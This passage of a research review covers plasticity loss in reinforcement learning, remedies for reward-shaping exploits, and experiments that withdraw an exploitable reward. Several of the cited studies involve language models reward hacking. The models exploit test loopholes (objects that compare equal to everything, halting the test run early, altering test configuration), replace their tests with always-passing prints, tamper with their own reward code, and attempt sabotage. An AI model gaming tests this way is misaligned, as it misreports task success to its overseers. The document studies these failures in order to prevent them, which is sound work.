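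Researchers also describe a broader loss of plasticity, the ability to learn from new data. *AltNet* (2025) considers a network to have lost plasticity if further training improves it less effectively than it would improve a freshly initialised network, and states that the precise cause remains unknown. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two mechanisms from theory and focuses on one, the weakening of the gradients that drive learning.

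Agents may lose much of their plasticity, or ability to learn, early in training, while a bad shaping term is still in place. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained SAC agents on three simulated control tasks with added noise and found that plasticity loss was greatest early in training. In their hardest settings, however, unstable value estimates did more damage than gradual plasticity loss, so an agent that fails to recover has not necessarily lost the ability to learn.

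Plasticity may also depend on how random the policy is. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied PPO agents that draw continuous actions, such as motor forces, from a bell curve. The curve's width significantly affected how much plasticity the agents lost. If the same holds for agents that have learned an exploit, an overconfident policy and a less adaptable network may be related problems.

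### Choosing a cure

An entropy bonus, which favours random actions, works best if it is present before the exploit develops. In the two-action case, a bonus of strength τ stops p from falling below

1/(1 + e^(Δ′/τ))

With Δ′ = 1, this is 0.0067 for τ = 0.2 but only 0.000045 for τ = 0.1, so the stronger bonus keeps the agent in the range where recovery is fairly quick. But it also prevents the agent from fully committing to the right action later. If Δ is also 1, the agent will keep choosing the wrong action 0.7% of the time until the designer removes the entropy bonus. Mei and colleagues suggest training with such a bonus first and then turning it off.

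Adding the entropy bonus after the policy has learned the exploit helps much less. At p = 0.0001 and τ = 0.1, it only roughly doubles the initial speed of recovery, because the factor p(1 − p) also shrinks the entropy gradient. In the Mountain Car experiment, Garg and colleagues found that an entropy bonus did not seem to help the standard method recover from the swap.

A reset gives part or all of the network new random weights. This removes the inflated estimates, and also the overconfident policy if the reset covers the layers that choose actions. Nikishin and colleagues reset their agents periodically but kept the replay buffer, which let the reset network learn quickly from old experience. Averaged across control tasks without the best and worst quarters of results, SAC's score rose from 501 to 656, and the score of DrQ, which learns from images, rose from 569 to 762. Emptying the buffer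 at each reset greatly reduced performance.

To use a reset against an exploit, the designer must remove the bonus from the stored rewards, or the new weights will learn the same loop. The buffer must also contain enough visits to the goal, which a shuttling agent may not have collected. PPO normally has no such buffer, so a full reset means starting training again. Combining resets with other treatments does not always help. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that resets with layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network at a standard scale, did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise they tested.

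Restoring a checkpoint from before the exploit became entrenched keeps the skills the agent had already learned, such as walking, and discards the later training that made it overconfident. In the softmax calculation, 1/p grows in proportion to the time spent on the exploit, so a checkpoint from a tenth of the way through that period cuts recovery time to about a tenth. This argument for rollback rests on arithmetic, not on an experiment. The designer should choose the checkpoint by its base return, not its shaped reward. The restored critic's value estimates may also include the bonus, and a replay buffer from after the checkpoint would bring back the exploiting agent's data.

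Retraining from scratch removes old values, policies, data and damage to the network, including damage that nobody has identified. It also requires the most training and discards everything useful the agent has learned. The new agent still needs some way to find the goal. In DoorKey-8×8, agents trained on the base reward alone almost always failed, so a designer would need to replace the faulty bonus with a safer one, not just delete it.

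A designer can use a small version of the buffer experiment to help choose a fix, by training a fresh network on the old agent's corrected data. If the network learns the task, the data are adequate and a reset may be enough. If it fails, the agent probably needs new experience, which it can get by exploring more or by restarting from a checkpoint that still visits the goal.

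## What agents did after the exploitable reward was withdrawn

Few researchers have withdrawn an exploitable reward and observed what the agent did next. Some, including Bansal and colleagues in their sumo contests, withdrew it before the exploit dominated the agent's behavior, and so tested whether withdrawal could prevent this. Others withdrew it afterwards, which tested whether the agent would stop using the exploit.

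### Withdrawal before the exploit took over

Zhao, Cao and Hu, in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (October 2026), trained a language model to edit film trailers. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, can view images and call tools that sample video frames or analyse sound. The four kinds of task were choosing shots, ordering them, trimming them, and adding sound and transitions. The base reward was a score from 0 to 1 for the finished edit. Training lasted 50 updates on 716 tasks from 43 films, and the researchers tested each trained model four times on 81 tasks from six other films.

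The shaping term was a process reward, a reward for individual steps. Another language model scored each of the agent's turns as 1, 0 or −1, and the researchers averaged three such scores per turn. A turn could earn 1 by finding useful information, verifying a correction or advancing the edit. Repetition lowered the score only if the agent issued the same command and got the same output three turns in a row, so an agent could avoid the penalty by looking at slightly different frames each time. The program normalised the scores before applying the shaping weight, so lowering the weight reduced their influence.

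One agent trained on the finished edit alone. A second also received the process reward at a constant weight of 0.5. A third started from a copy of the second agent at update 20, after which its weight at update u was

0.5 × (1 − (u − 20)/10)³

The weight on the third agent's process reward was 0.36 at update 21, 0.06 at update 25 and zero from update 30 onward. When the weight was held constant, the score for finished edits began to fall after update 30 while the process reward kept rising. By then the third agent no longer received any process reward.

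| | Untrained | Finished edit only | Constant process reward | Decayed process reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Unfinished attempts | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Tool calls per attempt | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Images viewed per attempt | 32.2 | 84.2 | 143.6 | 129.8 |
| Characters of reasoning per turn | 644 | 618 | 761 | 1,035 |

The agent with the constant process reward kept gathering evidence and often hit a limit on turns, context or output before it delivered an edit. The agent with the decayed reward usually finished within those limits and had the highest score. But after about 20 updates without the process reward, it still called tools nearly twice as often as the agent that had never received that reward.

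Those extra calls were useful on some tasks but not on others. The next table compares an agent that never received the process reward with an agent whose process reward decayed.

| Task | Turns, never received | Turns, decayed | Score, never received | Score, decayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing shots | 34.8 | 31.6 | 0.821 | 0.804 |
| Ordering shots | 32.3 | 52.5 | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Trimming shots | 37.7 | 54.3 | 0.356 | 0.348 |
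| Sound and transitions | 65.4 | 75.7 | 0.201 | 0.293 |

On sound and transitions, the agent took ten extra turns and scored almost 50% higher, which accounts for most of the overall gain. On trimming, it took 17 extra turns and scored slightly lower, so the residual behaviour there looks wasteful. Ordering is harder to judge because the agent took 20 extra turns and scored only 0.05 higher on 15 test tasks. On choosing shots, it took no extra turns, while the agent with the constant process reward took 70.

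The agent with the decayed reward wrote more per turn than the one that kept receiving the process reward, so its longer reasoning may not be left over from the process reward. The reward for finished edits may have encouraged it after the process reward ended. The agent with the decayed reward also used phrases that suggest self-correction, such as "wait", in 36% of its turns, against 19% for the agent trained on finished edits alone. However, longer reasoning gives more chances to use such a phrase, and the rates per hundred characters are close, at about 3.5% and 3.1%.

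Zhao and colleagues trained each agent only once, and they chose when to reduce the weight after seeing a constant weight fail. A designer training an agent for the first time would not have the curve from that failed run to go by. The run with the reduced weight also ended too soon to show whether the remaining tool calls would have faded.

Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, withdrew a tool reward all at once. They rewarded a model for zooming, rotating and drawing on images correctly for 200 steps, then for correct answers and formatting for the next 200. The model kept calling tools in the second stage, and did so increasingly often. On rotated and flipped documents it scored 77.3, compared with 62.6 for a model rewarded for answers without any tool reward and 58.1 for a model that received the tool and answer rewards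 together. On questions about tables, the two-stage model did no better than the one trained on answers, scoring 70.2 against 70.6.

Another of their comparisons suggests that a flaw in an early reward can leave a model with wasteful habits. When the first stage included images that were already the right way up, the model often picked the original image and ignored the rotated ones. It then made 6.98 tool calls per document and scored 67.1. When the researchers left out the upright images, it made 4.26 calls and scored 79.4. If both versions also completed the second stage, as in the main experiment, 200 steps of training on answers did not remove the extra calls.

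Withdrawing a reward early can also remove guidance that the agent still needs. *From Sparse to Dense* (2025) describes classical control agents that received a potential-based shaping term for the first twelfth, sixth or quarter of training. The table shows their final performance, averaged over at least six runs.

| Task | Never shaped | Removed after 1/12 | Removed after 2/12 | Removed after 3/12 | Shaped throughout |
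|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a simulated spacecraft | 142.5 | 140.8 | 130.6 | 142.4 | 139.7 |
| Cart-pole with a moving goal | 0.14 | 1.55 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 3.88 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64.2 |

In the landing task, neither adding the shaping term nor removing it made a clear difference. The arm lost all its gains when the term was removed, presumably because it could not yet reach the target often enough to learn from the base reward. The term was potential-based, so these agents had no exploit to keep, but a designer could easily mistake a failure like the arm's for behaviour left over from an exploit.

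### Withdrawal after the agent had learned the exploit

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) let an exploit become common before they withdrew its reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open language model for programming, on contest problems and rewarded it for the share of tests its program passed. The tests were incomplete and had three loopholes. A program could return an object that compares equal to everything, stop the test run early, or add a configuration file that changes how the tests work. The researchers also used a complete set of tests that did not affect the reward, and counted an attempt as an exploit if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and less than 0.1 on the complete ones.

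The exploit rate passed 0.25 at about step 164. At about step 180, when the rate was 0.40, the researchers copied the model and continued training each copy with a different reward, without telling the model about the change.

One copy of the model switched to the complete tests. Its exploit rate fell from 0.40 to 0.06 within 20 steps and later to 0.03, while its share of fully honest solutions recovered towards 0.49. Theory predicts a far slower change for an agent that almost never tries anything except its exploit, but this model was still doing something else in 60% of its attempts, so it had plenty of other behaviour to learn from. The complete tests also gave partial credit, unlike the base reward in the corridor.

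The model's ability to recognise exploits barely changed as its exploit rate collapsed. The researchers showed the model a fixed set of exploiting programs and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and how. Two other language models graded the answers. The recognition score, which is the share of programs for which the model did well on all three questions, was 0.74 at the switch and stayed at about 0.73 afterwards.

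A good code reviewer needs to recognise exploits, so that skill isn't harmful in itself. But the model also relapsed quickly when the researchers brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps on the complete ones. The exploit rate passed 0.25 again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The researchers link this speed to the knowledge the model had kept. In a separate experiment, they suppressed the internal activity patterns associated with that knowledge. The exploit rate fell by 26 percentage points while accuracy on ordinary coding hardly changed, which suggests that the knowledge contributes to the exploit.

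The remaining 3% of exploits could also explain much of the quick relapse. In the two-action softmax model from the previous section, an action that starts at 0.3% takes about ten times as long to reach 25% as one that starts at 3%. A model that still exploits the tests occasionally will soon be rewarded for it, regardless of what it can explain when asked. The comparison with 164 steps is also not quite fair, because that count began with a model that had none of this training. A better comparison would be a model trained for 260 steps on the complete tests before its first exposure to the flawed ones.

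Another copy received a random number between 0 and 1 as its reward. Its rate of exploit-like answers fell to between 0.04 and 0.07, and over 70 steps its recognition score fell from 0.74 towards 0.15, roughly the level of an honest model. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the ability persists under a consistent reward, even a correct one, but decays under an inconsistent one.

In simple theory, a reward unrelated to behaviour favours no behaviour on average, so the exploit rate should drift rather than collapse. Another possible explanation for the collapse is that training on noise damaged the model more generally, which a test of its ordinary coding ability could reveal. The researchers also did not return this copy to the flawed tests, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a model with a low recognition score relapses more slowly. Random rewards are therefore not yet a plausible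 remedy.

Three more copies trained on tests with two of the three loopholes closed. After 60 steps, their rates for the remaining exploit were 0.61, 0.54 and 0.49, all higher than the total rate at the switch. The models had moved to whichever loophole still worked. A designer who withdraws one of several exploitable bonuses could similarly see the agent move from circling one milestone to circling another.

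Flawed tests are only an analogue of a shaping term. The flawed score equals the correct score plus an error, which can be treated as a shaping term with a weight of 1. Switching to the complete tests removes the error and leaves the base reward. But no designer added that error to guide the model, and nobody could have reduced its weight separately. Removing a real shaping term also often leaves only a sparse base reward. The tests graded whole programs, so the model had no loop to repeat within an attempt. The experiment is good evidence that an exploit can vanish from behaviour and return quickly, but much weaker evidence of how long a robot or a game-playing agent would take to recover.

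### Penalties, partial fixes and other later training

Other researchers have tried to remove a learned exploit by penalising it rather than withdrawing its reward. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a small language model on tasks where it could earn more by breaking a stated rule. In one of the two resource tasks, the model had to complete jobs with a limited allowance of calls to an outside service, and exceeding the allowance let it do more real work. Shen then continued training two copies of a model that had learned to break the rules, one with a penalty of 1 for any violation and one without. The penalty reduced profitable violations on both resource tasks but did not eliminate them.

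Applying the penalty from the start worked better. On the service task, the model broke the allowance in 8.3% of 48 attempts and never profited from it, whereas a model trained without the penalty committed profitable violations in 70.8% of attempts.

Shen's work also gives a reason to withdraw an exploitable reward from every task. In another experiment, only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded violations, yet after 128 updates the model committed profitable violations in 97.9% of its attempts on restricted service tasks. These models trained on the mixture from the beginning, so the experiment tested whether they would learn an exploit, not whether they would unlearn one. But if rewarding an exploit in a quarter of the tasks is enough to teach it, a designer can't expect a model to unlearn it while that many tasks still reward it.

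*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar advantage for prevention. The model learned to exploit its tests from example solutions, before reinforcement learning began. Three later treatments each brought the exploit rate below 20%, but only one, a reward penalty, preserved performance on the real task. When the researchers instead removed the exploiting examples from the data and repeated the training, the exploit rate stayed near zero.

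A repaired reward may also have new flaws. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) used a learned model of people's preferences as the reward. Retraining this model with about 15,000 examples aimed at known exploits, added to the original 30,000 or so, made no useful difference. The agent's real performance still rose and then fell while its reward kept climbing. An agent that goes on exploiting a repaired reward may therefore have picked up a new habit that the new reward encourages, rather than kept its old one.

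An exploit can fade and return without any change in the reward, so a short quiet period doesn't prove that a model has abandoned it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes two small language models that could rewrite the tests for their own programs. At first they replaced the tests with new ones that their programs also failed, so they received little reward and turned to solving the problems. After a dozen or so steps, at about step 25, they began replacing the tests with print statements that always passed, and this exploit then dominated training.

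Earlier work on language models found that later training does not always fully remove exploitative behaviour. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks with increasingly serious exploits, beginning with flattery. A small fraction of the time, the trained models rewrote their own reward code, which they had never been trained to do. Retraining a model not to exploit the early tasks made tampering in the later ones less common but did not eliminate it.

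MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model information about exploits and trained it on real coding tasks where those exploits worked. The model learned the exploits and began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting sabotage. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. More varied safety training was effective, as was preventing the exploits. The safety training covered different situations from those in which the model had learned the exploits, so the results show how far good behaviour spreads but do not show what happens when the original reward is withdrawn.

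### A withdrawal test

None of these experiments combines a true shaping term, an established exploit and an agent that never received the term. A developer who has an exploiting agent and can afford to train a second one could run such a test:

1. Train an agent with the shaping term until it exploits the term regularly. Save the agent, including its critic and any stored experience.
2. Remove the term from the reward and from the stored experience, and continue training. Keep a copy training with the term, to check that the exploit would otherwise have continued.
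3. Train another agent from the original starting point without the term, for the same total number of steps. If it can't learn the task unaided, give it a safe substitute such as a potential.
4. Compare the two agents' base return and how often each performs the exploit.
5. Restore the term for both agents, and count the steps until each one's exploit rate passes a limit chosen in advance.

The corridor shows what a complete recovery would look like. Suppose an agent using tabular Q-learning with full updates has unlearned the loop and gone to G for many episodes. It values going on from M at 9.90 and stepping back at 9.70. If the designer restores the bonus for every entry into M, the agent's next arrival raises its estimate for moving from A to M to 10.80. It still goes on to G because it has not yet updated its estimate for stepping back. The first time it steps back at random, that estimate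 rises to 10.69, which is higher than its estimate for going on, so it prefers the exploit again.

If the agent picks a random direction on 10% of its moves, this takes about 20 visits to M on average. An agent that had never received the bonus would have the same estimates and take just as long. A quick relapse therefore doesn't prove that an agent has kept anything from its earlier training. Relapsing sooner than an agent that never received the bonus would be a sign that it has.

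The developer should carefully measure the exploit rate just before the term returns, since even a very low rate can speed up a relapse. If an agent exploits in 0.3% of its attempts, a test of 100 attempts will show no exploits about 74% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one requires about 1,000 attempts. The developer should also repeat step 5 after several lengths of training without the term. Beigi and colleagues tried only 80 steps, so their results don't show whether 800 would have slowed the relapse.

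When the agent is a language model, each test attempt should also start with an empty context, so that it measures the effects of training rather than of what the model has just read. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) found that a model that had cheated once in a series of games almost always cheated again while it could still see the earlier games. The test should include tasks unlike those used after the withdrawal, because MacDiarmid and colleagues' model behaved so differently in chat and as an agent.

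If the agent keeps some extra behaviour but no longer sacrifices base return, the developer can limit that behaviour to check whether it is worthwhile. For the trailer-editing agent, this would mean capping tool calls at the number made by the agent that never received the process reward. If the trimming score stayed the same and the sound score fell, the extra calls would be wasteful for trimming but useful for sound. If the agent relapses unusually fast, the developer has to keep the exploitable term out of all later training, or return to a checkpoint from before the exploit and rerun the test.
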